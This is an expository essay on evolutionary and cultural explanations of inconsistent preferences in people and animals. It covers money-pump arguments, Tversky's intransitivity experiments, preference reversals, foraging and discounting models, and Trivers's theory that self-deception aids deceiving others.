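# Why people are inconsistent: evolutionary and cultural explanations, and whether selection or training produces coherent agents

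## What does it mean to say that people are incoherent?

Psychologists, economists, philosophers and evolutionary biologists study inconsistency in what people want, say and believe. People praise honesty but pad their expense claims, resolve to save but then spend, and keep a high opinion of their own driving after several accidents. Some researchers attribute this to the way brains evolved, others to culture. The boldest evolutionary explanation holds that natural selection favoured hypocrisy and self-deception because they are useful in social life. If so, this also bears on whether selecting or training AI agents for success tends to give them coherent goals.

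All of these claims require a definition of inconsistency, because the everyday word covers several largely unrelated failings.

### Coherence and the money pump

People are incoherent when their choices don't fit any one stable ranking of outcomes. The ranking can be odd, so someone who puts matchsticks above diamonds is coherent as long as every choice follows that order. Coherence requires transitivity, which means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) considers giving each option x a number u(x), so that one option gets a higher number than another exactly when the person prefers it. This is possible only if the preferences are transitive, and if the list of options is finite or countable, transitivity is also enough.

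The standard argument that intransitive preferences are a defect is the money pump, in which an agent with cyclic preferences makes a series of trades, each of which it likes, and ends up with what it had at the start and less money. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 unit of money for any swap it likes. If it starts with A, a trader can sell it C for A, then B for C, then A for B. The agent then has A again and 3 units less, and the trader can repeat the cycle. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a philosophical study, opens with a version in which a corrupt dean charges a new professor $20 for each "better" contract, until the professor is back to his first contract and $60 poorer.

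An agent that foresees the whole series of swaps can avoid paying for nothing. It knows that it would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would leave it with A after three payments. It would rather stop at C, having paid once for something it wanted. But *Money-Pump Arguments* shows that a trader can defeat this foresight by reordering the offers. The agent again starts with A, and the trader first offers to end the game if it pays 1 unit to keep A. If the agent refuses, he offers B, and if it refuses again, he offers C. Reasoning backwards, the agent sees that it would take C over A at the last step, so at the second step it would be choosing between B and C, and would take B. Its first choice is therefore between B and A minus 1 unit. It prefers A to B even at that price, so it pays to keep A, which it could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

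Philosophers dispute how much this proves about real agents. It does at least show what a cycle can cost.

### Four things that go by one name

People are most obviously incoherent when no single ranking of the options fits all their choices. A person might choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, or choose X over Y when the question is worded one way and Y over X when it is worded another.

Preferences that change over time fail the requirement of stability. In January a man may prefer $110 on 1 March to $100 on the last day of February, but when that last day arrives, he may want the $100 immediately. His ranking is transitive on each date, yet he can still lose money, because he would pay a dollar in January to swap the $100 for the $110 and another dollar in February to swap back.

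The stated–revealed gap is the difference between what an agent says it values and what its choices favour. People can also be incoherent by holding beliefs that conflict with evidence they have, which doesn't involve what they say or what they want.

Hypocrisy, meaning professing or enforcing a standard while breaking it oneself, is a case of the stated–revealed gap, and a hypocrite's preferences can still be transitive. Suppose a manager lectures her staff on punctuality and arrives at ten. She most prefers that they come on time while she sleeps in, then that everyone is punctual, and least that everyone is late. This ranking is transitive, so no trader could get her to trade in a circle, and the lecture is a sensible way to pursue her first choice. Her staff see a contradiction because they treat "being punctual" as one outcome, while she distinguishes their punctuality from her own.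 This is apparent incoherence, meaning behaviour that looks incoherent to an observer, whether or not a consistent aim lies behind it.

There have to be limits on how finely we can split outcomes. *Money-Pump Arguments* points out that without them, every sequence of choices would count as rational, because we could always find some distinction to justify it.

Self-deception means forming or keeping a favourable belief by handling evidence in a biased way. An amateur investor who remembers his winners and forgets his losers may think he is gifted. He always prefers more money to less, and his choices fit a single ranking, so he never trades A for B, B for C, and then C for A. He still loses money on poor trades because he overestimates his own skill.

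Evidence for one kind of inconsistency is very weak evidence for another. Even a thorough hypocrite with flattering delusions can be coherent in the strict sense, and cyclic preferences can occur in someone who is scrupulously honest.

### Cycles in the laboratory

Before 1969, a number of experiments had looked for cyclic preferences in people and found no significant case. Tversky set out to design a situation that would produce them, using five gambles.

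| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card showed the prize in dollars but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Between neighbours such as a and b, the odds look nearly the same but the prizes clearly differ. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in odds and take the larger prize. Between a and e, the difference in odds is too big to ignore, so he expected the same people to choose e. Their preferences would then form a cycle, with each gamble preferred to the next but e preferred to a.

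Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose early choices hinted at this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each of them judged every pair 20 times, knowing that a gamble they had chosen would decide their pay. The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. Six of the eight had majority choices that formed a cycle, and the result was significant for five of them by Tversky's test. One student accurately described his own rule, which was to go by the prize when two gambles were close and by the odds when they were far apart, but he doubted that it could make his preferences intransitive. The participants told Tversky they were "almost certain" that their preferences were transitive.

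Tversky had picked these people because they seemed likely to show the effect, and he claimed only that reliable cycles can occur. Later analysis weakened the evidence even for that claim. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) recount in *Violations of transitive preference* that Iverson and Falmagne found an error in his statistical test in 1985 and, with a corrected test, could reject transitivity for only one of the eight participants. More accurate methods raise that number to three.

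Choices can also look cyclic when a person's preferences are transitive but change over time. Suppose someone ranks three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, each a third of the time. Each ranking is transitive, but over many trials this person will pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times in three. Statisticians can test for this because, if a person only switches among transitive rankings, the share of choices for x over y, plus the share for y over z, minus the share for x over z, cannot exceed 1. For gambles a, c and e, Tversky's first participant scores 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15. With 20 choices per pair, luck might produce some of that excess, but a later Bayesian analysis that Ranyard and colleagues review found strong evidence against shifting transitive rankings for three of the eight participants. Across four replications with Tversky's gambles, the figure was about a quarter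 of participants.

Researchers also disagree about the rule behind the cycles. Birnbaum (2010) found that few people's choices fit any rule of the type Tversky proposed, in which people ignore small differences. In the reanalysis by Ranyard and colleagues, about a fifth of participants were better described by a rule that uses all the information and weighs a gain in odds against a loss in prize. The share of people with cyclic preferences can also exceed a quarter. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2016) used lotteries based on a mathematical paradox, in which A usually pays more than B, B usually pays more than C, and C usually pays more than A. They found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of choices. The share seems to depend a good deal on how the gambles are designed.

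### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

A second demonstration of incoherence needs only two bets and two ways of asking about them. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) paired a safe bet with a long shot of nearly equal expected value. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. In their first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose between the bets in each pair and, about an hour later, named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

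The students chose the safe bet about half the time. But 127 of them (73%) put the higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 students never made it, whereas carelessness would have produced reversals in both directions.

That experiment involved only imaginary money. In another, 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel for real winnings, after long instructions and two chances to reconsider. Six reversed at every opportunity and five more did so sometimes. Reversals were less frequent in an experiment that asked for buying prices rather than selling prices, mainly because people no longer put such inflated prices on the long shots.

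Lichtenstein and Slovic then interviewed eleven of the students who had played for real money and tried to talk them out of their inconsistent answers. When milder persuasion failed, they described a money pump, in which the experimenter sells you the long shot at your own high price, swaps it for the safe bet you prefer, buys that back at your own low price and keeps the difference. Six students changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three did so only after hearing about the pump. The other two refused to change anything and insisted that both sets of answers expressed their true feelings.

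The proposed explanation is that people answer the two questions in different ways. Someone naming a price starts from the amount to win and adjusts it downwards, usually by too little. Someone choosing has no such starting point and can compare the odds directly. If this is right, people may have no settled ranking for either question to reveal, which is a more radical failure of coherence than a cycle in their preferences.

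Economists had reason to hope that the result was an artefact. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), Grether and Plott reported a series of experiments designed "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". The reversals persisted, and by their measure real payment made them stronger, though later theorists have questioned the measure.

### How a behaviour works and why it evolved

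"He starts from the prize and adjusts too little" explains how a reversal comes about, but not why people have minds that work this way. An evolutionary explanation has to concern fitness, the expected contribution of offspring, or of gene copies, to later generations. The two kinds of explanation don't compete, and a successful explanation of how the mind works is no evidence for any particular explanation of why it evolved that way. Much loose writing about evolution and the mind comes from forgetting this.

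An evolutionary account can classify a trait as an adaptation, a by-product or a mismatch. A trait is an adaptation if it spread because of its effect on fitness. If preference reversals were an adaptation, ancestors who priced and chose by different rules would have left more descendants because their answers disagreed, which is hard to believe. It is much easier to believe that reversals are a by-product, a trait that exists because it comes with something else that was selected. Quick rules of thumb save time and effort, but they occasionally produce contradictions. A mismatch is a trait that served fitness in past conditions but fails in present ones. A strong appetite for fat is a plausible example, useful when food was scarce but harmful where fatty food is easy to get. A trait can fit more than one category, since a harmless by-product may become harmful when conditions change.

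In *Hypocrisy*, the psychologist Robert Kurzban argues that brains, like bodies, consist of specialised systems with different functions, and that some of these conflict. For example, one system motivates us to eat cheeseburgers and another motivates us to stay healthy. Psychologists call such a system a module if it has limited access to information in the other systems. Kurzban concludes that because different systems produce a person's various words and actions, these are bound to disagree at some point. This is a reasonable account of how people come to be inconsistent, but it doesn't fully explain why. It makes hypocrisy look like a by-product of specialisation, but doesn't explain why selection left the systems so poorly coordinated, or why the disagreements so often favour the person who has them.

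Inconsistency appears to be harmful. An animal that would give up food to cycle through its options and end up where it started should, over enough generations, lose out to one that would not. Lichtenstein and Slovic, following Tversky, suggested part of an explanation for why inconsistency persists: shortcuts save effort, and they do little harm in a world that is not set up to exploit them. That may well be true of weather and berries. But people live among other people, who notice and exploit each other's weaknesses. Nine of the eleven students in those interviews could also correct their answers within minutes once somebody pressed them. If inconsistency is harmful and people can already correct it, why has natural selection not removed it?

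## Can natural selection favour choices that look inconsistent?

Natural selection removes a trait only if it reduces the number of offspring, so incoherence can survive if it has little effect on reproduction or comes with something useful. A choice may also look inconsistent because the observer has misdescribed it. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, use both ideas to explain why animals seem to make bad decisions. Some of these decisions are side effects of rules that work well overall, while others only seem bad because biologists were wrong about which decision was best.

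Biologists and economists have proposed several mechanisms of both kinds. Most produce choices that only look incoherent, and none requires deception.

### Hungry birds and useless options

A person who chooses soup over cake at seven and cake over soup at eight hasn't contradicted herself, because she has eaten in between. A change like this is easy to miss in animal experiments. Experimenters can't tell an animal what is on offer, so it has to learn by eating, which changes how hungry it is when the test begins.

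Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, suspected that this explained some reports of irrational animals. Many of those reports involved decoys, options worse than the ones already available. Adding a decoy shouldn't change a coherent chooser's preference between the other options, a requirement called independence of irrelevant alternatives. A weaker requirement, regularity, is that adding an option should never increase the share of choices an existing option receives. Experimenters had found that people and hummingbirds violate such requirements.

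In the experiment, starlings chose between a large meal after a long delay and a small meal after a short one. There were two possible decoys, and the birds waited 60 seconds between trials.

| Option | Food | Delay | Food per minute, counting the 60-second wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large meal | 5 units | 10 s | 4.3 |
| Small meal | 2 units | 4 s | 1.9 |
| Rich decoy | 5 units | 20 s | 3.8 |
| Poor decoy | 1 unit | 4 s | 0.9 |

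Both decoys give half as much food per second of delay as the two main meals. But the wait between trials takes up most of each session, so a bird trained with the rich decoy eats a good deal more than one trained with the poor decoy.

In one experiment, the researchers replaced the decoys with extra food, in the amounts that each decoy would have supplied. The birds chose the large meal more often when they had received less extra food, so hunger alone could shift the preference.

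In another experiment, twelve starlings trained with real decoys. Six ate whatever the decoys provided, and they preferred the large meal more strongly when the decoy was the poor one, though the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). The researchers gave the other six extra food to even out the totals, and the difference disappeared. The group without extra food also broke the regularity rule in one comparison between the two decoy conditions. Neither group broke it when the researchers compared trials with and without the decoy within one condition, where intake was the same.

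The absence of an effect in only six birds proves little, but the timing is better evidence. In the uncontrolled group, the preference for the large meal grew faster during a session with the poor decoy than with the rich one, as it should if a difference in hunger was building up. This difference did not appear in the group with equal intake.

To explain the link between hunger and choice, Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that animals may keep sampling the poorer option in case conditions have changed, and may do this more when they are well fed because a missed mouthful then matters less. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* fits this suggestion. One monkey in that study, Ada, showed several preference cycles among foods when she was full.

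Similar reasoning may explain an earlier result with grey jays. One group had practised choosing between one raisin and three, and a second group between one raisin and one. The second group was later more willing to reach deep into a tube, where a bird is presumably in more danger, to get three raisins. The original researchers attributed this to a cognitive bias. But the first group had collected about 62 raisins by then and the second about 25, so the second group may have needed the food more.

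If hunger is the explanation, the birds' choices only look incoherent, because each bird's choices fit one ranking once we include its reserves in the description of the outcome. Splitting outcomes finely enough can make any choices look consistent, but here the finer description also predicted that equal feeding would abolish the effect. That was a risky prediction, and it came true. Schuck-Paim and colleagues don't claim that hunger explains every inconsistency in animals, and it doesn't explain the choices of Tversky's students, who chose between gambles described on cards.

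Past hunger can also have a lasting effect on choice. Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, review experiments in which birds, insects and fish preferred a food source they had got to know when hungry, sometimes over a more profitable one. Present hunger doesn't explain this preference, because the animal faces both options at once. But an animal that overrates one food can still rank its options consistently, so this is a mistake about value rather than incoherence. Simulations suggest that selection can favour this way of learning where conditions change slowly between rich and poor, because the right choice matters most in poor conditions.

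### Options that may not last

An animal's best choice also depends on which options will still be available afterwards. Suppose a forager has two hours of daylight left. Mussels would give it 2 units of food for an hour's work, but the tide will cover them after that hour. Nuts would give it 4 units for an hour's work and will still be there later. Roots would give it 3 units, but only after two hours of digging.

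If it finds mussels and nuts, it should take the mussels first and then the nuts, for 6 units. If it finds nuts and roots, it should take the nuts, which give 4 units rather than 3. If it finds roots and mussels, it should dig for the roots, which give 3 units rather than 2. An observer who records only what the forager goes to first will conclude that it prefers mussels to nuts, nuts to roots, and roots to mussels. These preferences form a cycle, even though the forager got as much food as it could every time.

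McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, reached a similar result with a more general model. The animal in their model maximises its long-run rate of food gain, so it must allow for the chance that a present option will soon vanish or that a better one will soon return. If it starts on a food that takes a long time to eat, it may miss the better one. The food absent from the choice differs from pair to pair, and so does the amount the animal risks losing by being busy. Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014) reports that, for some food values and some probabilities of appearing and vanishing, the best policy is to choose B over A, C over B, and A over C.

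*Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, a University of Bristol press release about the model, applies the idea to a property developer who renovates one house at a time. House B may be the better purchase when only A and B are for sale. But because houses take different amounts of time to renovate, A can become the best purchase when house C comes on the market.

An earlier model, in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007), showed that an option can also affect a choice without being taken, by acting as insurance against a run of bad luck. A small bird might gamble on a rich but unreliable feeding site if a poor but steady one is nearby, since it can switch to the steady site if its reserves run low. Without the steady site, the same gamble might kill it. Each pair of options provides different insurance, so the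 best choices from these pairs need not fit a single ranking.

The economist Herbert Gintis told Nature News that nothing in the 2014 results was anomalous, because the animal really has more than three options. He is clearly right about the forager, whose real options are "mussels, then nuts", "nuts", "roots" and "mussels", worth 6, 4, 3 and 2 units. It always takes the best one available. Fawcett and colleagues make the related point that the axioms of rational choice apply to one-off choices, and that for an animal that chooses repeatedly, the one-off choice is between complete rules for what to do in every situation it might meet. By that standard, the animal's choices only look incoherent.

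This defence is weaker in the laboratory, where the options on one trial usually carry no information about the next. An animal may respond as if they did, because in its natural environment they do. Its behaviour would then be mismatched to the experiment. We could still describe the animal as coherent but wrong about the future, though it would lose food either way.

The models show that a cycle can be optimal under some conditions, but not that any animal's cycles actually arise this way. Fawcett and colleagues warn that one adaptive explanation doesn't rule out others. They predict that many such biases should be strongest in species whose food supply fluctuates a lot, so fruit and nectar specialists might show some of them more than grazers do. Tanya Latty, who found that slime moulds break the rule about irrelevant alternatives, suggested a more direct test to Nature News, in which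 animals learn to forage for items with different chances of disappearing and coming back.

### Waiting when the danger is unknown

A man may prefer $110 on 1 March to $100 the day before, but switch to the $100 when that day comes. Neither hunger nor vanishing food explains this reversal. In *Evolution and irrationality*, Collins notes that evolutionary models of patience generally don't produce such reversals, and he singles out a paper by the biologist Peter Sozou as a useful exception.

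In Sozou's 1998 model, an animal that waits for a reward may lose it, for instance because a rival gets there first. If the hazard rate (the rate of loss per day) is a constant λ, the reward survives for t days with probability e^(−λt). An agent that knows λ will discount exponentially, so its choice between two rewards five days apart will be the same whether they are due this week or next year.

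Sozou's agent doesn't know λ. It begins with an exponential prior, a distribution in which low hazards are more likely than high ones, with density (1/k)e^(−λ/k) and mean k. To find the overall chance that a reward survives for t days, we average over all the possible hazards:

∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

This is a hyperbola, a curve that psychologists have often fitted to the choices of people and animals. It falls steeply at first and then flattens out. Rewards that face a high hazard are mostly lost early, so a reward that lasts a long time probably faced a low hazard.

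If k is 0.2 a day, an agent choosing between 10 units of food now and 15 units in five days values the 15 units at 15/(1 + 1) = 7.5, so it takes the 10. If both rewards come twenty days later, it values the 10 units at 10/(1 + 4) = 2 and the 15 units at 15/(1 + 5) = 2.5, so it prefers to wait for the 15. The agent's choices look exactly like those of the man with his two dates.

But suppose the twenty days go by and both the agent and the rewards are still there. This is evidence that the hazard is low. Updating by Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by e^(−20λ), which gives another exponential distribution with a mean of 1/(5 + 20) = 0.04 a day. The 15 units, now five days off, are worth 15/(1 + 0.2) = 12.5, against 10 for the reward available now, so the agent still waits. Both values have risen fivefold since the start, from 2 and 2.5 to 10 and 12.5, so their order can't have changed.

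So Sozou's model explains the curve but not the change of mind. It does show that one common pattern can be coherent, in which someone asked both questions on the same day takes the 10 units now but would wait for the 15 in the distant version. An agent that ignored the twenty days of evidence and went back to k = 0.2 would switch to the 10 units, but it would then be incoherent because it had failed to learn.

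The economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin come closer to explaining the change in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2005). In their model, the agent is uncertain about when a reward will arrive, and the possibility that it will arrive early matters most. Suppose the agent knows that the hazard of loss is 0.15 a day and that the reward may also arrive early, at a rate of 0.05 a day. A reward due in s days is then worth 0.25 + 0.75e^(−0.2s) of its full value. However distant the due date, this fraction never falls below 0.25, which is the chance that an early arrival comes before a loss.

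With these figures, 15 units due in 25 days are worth about 3.8 and 10 units due in 20 days about 2.6, so the agent starts by waiting for the 15. If nothing has arrived early or been lost by day 20, the agent switches to the 10 units, which it can have immediately, because the 15 units are still five days off and worth only 7.9. The agent really does change its mind, but it could have planned on the first day to wait for the larger reward in the hope that it would come early, and to give up on it if it hadn't come by day 20. If the rate of early arrival is zero, the agent chooses the 10 units from the start and doesn't switch.

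Dasgupta and Maskin therefore explain a change of mind, at least where food can ripen or turn up sooner than expected, and in those cases the incoherence is only apparent. But no bank will pay the man with two payment dates his $110 in January. If he inherited a habit of switching that suited uncertain arrival times, the habit is a mismatch, and his reversal is real and can cost him money. Nobody knows whether food arrived early often enough among our ancestors to produce such a habit.

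### Evolved attitudes to risk

Sozou's hazard threatens one animal at a time. When the same danger threatens a whole population, selection can favour behaviour that looks random.

In *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, Brennan and Lo (2012) imagine animals that nest either in a valley or on a plateau. On sunny days, which are 75% of days, a valley nest produces three offspring and a plateau nest produces none. On rainy days the valley floods and the numbers are reversed. Each animal inherits a fixed probability of choosing the valley. One simulation began with ten animals of each of five types, which differed in this probability.

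| Probability of choosing the valley | Population after 13 generations | After 25 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 87 | 0 |
| 50% | 462 | 61,131 |
| 75% | 31,149 | 173,996,290 |
| 90% | 435 | 7,203,495 |
| 100% | 15,943,230 | 0 |

The animals that always chose the valley averaged the most offspring, 2.25 each, and were far ahead until rain in the fourteenth generation drowned all their young. The type that chose the valley 75% of the time averaged only 1.875 offspring, but no weather could wipe it out. This result depends on all the animals sharing the same weather. If each nest flooded independently, the animals that always chose the valley would win.

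Economists call this behaviour probability matching, and people do it in the laboratory. Many people asked to guess the flips of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time will guess heads about 75% of the time. They are then right on 62.5% of flips, but they would be right on 75% if they always guessed heads.

Brennan and Lo's mathematics suggests that the winning behaviour involves no sacrifice in relative terms, although they call it a primitive version of altruism because each animal seems to give up offspring for the population. Selection depends on how many offspring an animal has relative to the average in its generation. When three quarters of the animals nest in the valley, the average is 2.25 offspring in sun and 0.75 in rain. A valley nest therefore produces 1.33 times the average on 75% of days, and a plateau nest produces 4 times the average on 25% of days. Averaged over all days,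 both come to exactly 1. The two options are equally good, so choosing between them by tossing a coin isn't incoherent. By contrast, someone who matches probabilities in a guessing game for money would do better to guess heads every time.

Price and Jones (2020), in *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk*, also start from the fact that growth multiplies, so one very bad year can undo any number of good ones. Their example is the herders of northern Kenya, who keep both goats and camels and shift towards camels as they get richer, even though goat herds grow three times as fast. This looks like poor business only if we ignore survival. A household that keeps mostly camels has nearly a 70% chance of lasting in the long term, compared with 0.4% for one that keeps only goats.

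Price and Jones conclude that selection should favour pessimism, which means giving good outcomes less weight than their probability warrants. A pessimistic agent violates the axioms of expected utility theory, which weights each outcome by its probability alone. But it still ranks all gambles in a single order, so its preferences cannot form a cycle, and it is incoherent only by a stricter standard than transitivity.

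*Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making* (Wu and Pulcu, 2026) reaches almost the opposite conclusion. Wu and Pulcu simulated competition between strategies that differed in their attitude to risk, how they weighted probabilities, and how randomly they chose. Among 15 strategies, risk-neutral agents did best when choices were fairly precise, and risk-seeking agents did best when choices were noisy. When 1,000 randomly generated strategies competed in each of 10,000 environments, the winners tended to be risk-seeking. Wu and Pulcu attribute this to better tracking of the difference in expected value between the two options. A taste for risk can exaggerate that difference, which may help a noisy agent avoid the worse option.

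The two conclusions differ largely because the models treat bad luck differently. Wu and Pulcu add up the rewards that a group collects, and food is never scarce, so the group can later recover from a run of losses. In Price and Jones's model, a disaster is permanent. A modeller can therefore make natural selection favour either caution or boldness by choosing the environment. If a model reproduces some human attitude to risk, that is not much evidence that the attitude evolved for the reason the model proposes.

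The same animal may also need to avoid risk at some times and seek it at others. *The emergence of variance-sensitivity with successful decision rules* cites studies in which animals tended to avoid variable rewards when they were getting enough food and seek them out when they were running short. A bird that needs ten seeds to survive the night should refuse a gamble if its usual site provides twelve, and accept one if the site provides eight. Its choices may look inconsistent from one day to the next, but they serve the same goal of surviving the night.

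### Conflict inside one animal

Most of the odd behaviour described so far serves one consistent aim. Kurzban's view of the brain as a set of specialised systems, however, implies that its parts can conflict, and does not explain why such conflict would survive selection. Adi Livnat and Nicholas Pippenger proposed an answer in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents* (2006). They analysed decision-making systems mathematically and found that, when computing capacity is limited, the best possible system can contain parts that behave like selfish agents in conflict with one another, even though the system as a whole serves a single purpose.

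A toy example, much simpler than their analysis, shows how economising can have this effect. Suppose an animal's brain is too small to weigh food against danger. One part steers it towards whichever of two feeding sites has more food, but another part rules out a site that is at least 2 points more dangerous than the other. Site A has 3 points of food and 3 of danger, site B has 2 of each, and site C has 1 of each. The animal chooses A over B and B over C, because each pair differs by only 1 point of danger. But it chooses C over A, because A is 2 points more dangerous. Tversky's students produced the same kind of cycle when they ignored small differences in odds.

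The three choices really are incoherent, since the animal's hunger hasn't changed, no site is about to vanish, and no finer description of the outcomes makes the choices fit together naturally. But the animal's brain could still be the best one available. If the sites in its environment usually differ a lot in either food or danger, the rule will rarely go wrong, and extra brain tissue might reduce the animal's fitness more than the occasional mistake does. The cycle would then be a by-product of the brain's simplicity.

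However, conflict between parts doesn't have to produce incoherent choices. The muscles that bend and straighten an arm pull in opposite directions, but together they can hold it still. Livnat and Pippenger explain why an optimal brain might be divided, but they don't show that its owner's preferences will be cyclic.

The biologist David Haig describes a deeper conflict, between the genes a person inherits from each parent. Suppose that helping a half-sibling, who has the same mother but a different father, means you have one fewer child and the half-sibling has three more. The half-sibling has a one in two chance of carrying a gene you inherited from your mother. For passing on that gene, the half-sibling's three extra children are equivalent on average to 1.5 of yours, which is more than the one you lose, so selection on that gene favours helping. The half-sibling has no such chance of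 carrying a gene you inherited from your father, unless the two fathers are related, so helping only reduces the number of copies of that gene passed on.

For most genes the difference has no effect, because cells use both copies in the same way. But mammals also have imprinted genes, where only the copy from one particular parent is active, and selection can push maternally and paternally active genes in opposite directions. Haig's theory predicts that active paternal copies will tend to make an infant demand more from its mother, since her other children may have a different father. Babies with Prader–Willi syndrome lack working paternal copies of certain genes on chromosome 15, and they suckle weakly, as the theory predicts. Later in childhood they develop an enormous appetite, which the theory can explain only with further assumptions.

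For Livnat and Pippenger, the whole animal still has one fitness to maximise. For Haig, no single quantity would suit all of a person's genes, so the genes themselves are in conflict. The person's choices can still be coherent, because opposing genes may settle into a stable compromise, such as helping a half-sibling only when the benefit is more than three times the loss to the helper. There is good evidence that imprinted genes affect growth and feeding, but the idea that they also explain why an ordinary adult agonises over a decision is much more speculative.

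### How consistent are animals?

*The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* lists transitive choices in primates, birds, fish, bees, fruit flies, nematodes and slime moulds, which suggests that selection does not often produce real preference cycles.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it sounds. *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive* reports that 36 of 40 female fish ranked three males without a cycle. But only two of the eight possible combinations of three pairwise choices are cyclic, so if the fish had chosen at random, 30 of the 40 would still have avoided a cycle on average. The difference is statistically significant but not overwhelming.

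*Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* (Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues, 2017) reports a harder test. Male flies chose between females from ten inbred lines, in all 45 possible pairs. Ten options allow many more cycles, but there were hardly any. The males scored 0.95 for transitivity, where 1 means no cycles, and males of an unrelated strain scored 0.99. Males still chose transitively when they were in the dark, blind, or unable to detect certain chemicals on the females.

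Each male made only one choice, though, so the researchers observed the ranking of a population, which can be consistent even if some of its members' rankings aren't. It's also unclear whether the ranking reflected the males' preferences or the females' willingness to mate. Females from the popular lines were quicker to accept a mate, and when the researchers corrected for this, transitivity fell to 0.88.

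Arbuthnott and colleagues also claim that the males' choices were adaptive, because the preferred females tended to have more offspring. This pattern holds only if we leave out one line of very fertile but unpopular females, and it disappears after correcting for the females' willingness to mate. The flies are therefore good evidence that mating follows a consistent order, but much weaker evidence that natural selection produced that order because it gives males more offspring.

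Reports of intransitivity have problems too. The review *Transitivity of preferences* reanalysed Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of humans and animals. It found that the results of many experiments designed to produce cycles are consistent with subjects switching between several transitive rankings.

D'Onofrio, Gastaldi and Addessi (2025), in *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys*, offered twelve capuchin monkeys a choice between a piece of a favourite food and the same piece together with a less popular food. The monkeys would eat both foods, so the pair seems obviously better. As a group they preferred the pair in every condition, but the number of monkeys with no clear preference varied with the extra food and the time between trials. When the extra food was one they rarely chose, eight of the twelve showed no clear preference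 with 10 seconds between trials, and five with 30 seconds. When the extra food was nearly as popular as the favourite, only one showed no clear preference at 10 seconds, and none at 30.

Earlier researchers had suggested that a dull extra item takes time to eat and so delays the next chance of something good. The effect of the interval fits this explanation, so the monkeys' indifference makes some sense. But it can't be the whole explanation, because five monkeys were still indifferent when they had 30 seconds to spare. Even so, a monkey that gives the dull food a value of zero has a stable, if slightly wasteful, ranking, so its preferences don't form a cycle.

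It is harder to justify an animal's preference for its favourite food alone over that food plus something else it would happily eat. D'Onofrio and colleagues cite earlier studies that found this preference in rhesus monkeys, dogs and pigeons. The pigeons showed it only when their food was unrestricted, which again suggests that animals choose less carefully when mistakes do little harm.

The clearest candidate for real incoherence is the nematode *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that the worms preferred the smell of trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, and isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, but diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The researchers ruled out the explanation that different worms had different transitive rankings, and traced the cycle to interactions between smells within single sensory neurons.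 Livnat and Pippenger's argument about limited capacity would lead us to expect something like this in an animal with only 302 neurons. But the researchers had to adjust the doses to find a combination that reliably produced a full cycle. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* found that when the worms choose between kinds and amounts of bacteria, their actual food, they pass a stricter test of coherence than the fruit flies faced.

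## How could deceiving yourself help you deal with other people?

People's mistakes about themselves tend to be flattering. Hunger, disappearing food and small brains can make an animal's choices look inconsistent, but they don't explain this pattern. If the mistakes came only from mental shortcuts, we might expect people to underrate their driving about as often as they overrate it. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that flattering mistakes persist because someone who believes his own lies is better at convincing other people of them.

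### From a sentence to a theory

In 1971 Trivers argued that selection can favour helping an unrelated animal if that animal later returns the favour, which he called reciprocal altruism. In a 2026 essay for the magazine Persuasion, the psychologist Steven Pinker explains that reciprocal altruism can evolve only under narrow conditions, because cheaters accept favours and give nothing back. Animals that trade favours have to recognise each other, remember who helped, and shun or punish those who didn't. But where everyone shuns known cheaters, a cheater benefits from passing for an honest partner.

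Trivers argued in a single sentence of his 1976 foreword to *The Selfish Gene*, Richard Dawkins's popular book on natural selection, that self-deception can help animals deceive others. If deceit is fundamental to animal communication, "there must be strong selection to spot deception", because animals that see through a trick lose less to it. Liars may then be caught through small signs that they know the truth. Selection should therefore favour some self-deception, which keeps certain facts and motives out of the liar's consciousness so that he doesn't give them away. Pinker (2011), in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, suggests that Trivers's sentence may be the most profound for its length in the social sciences.

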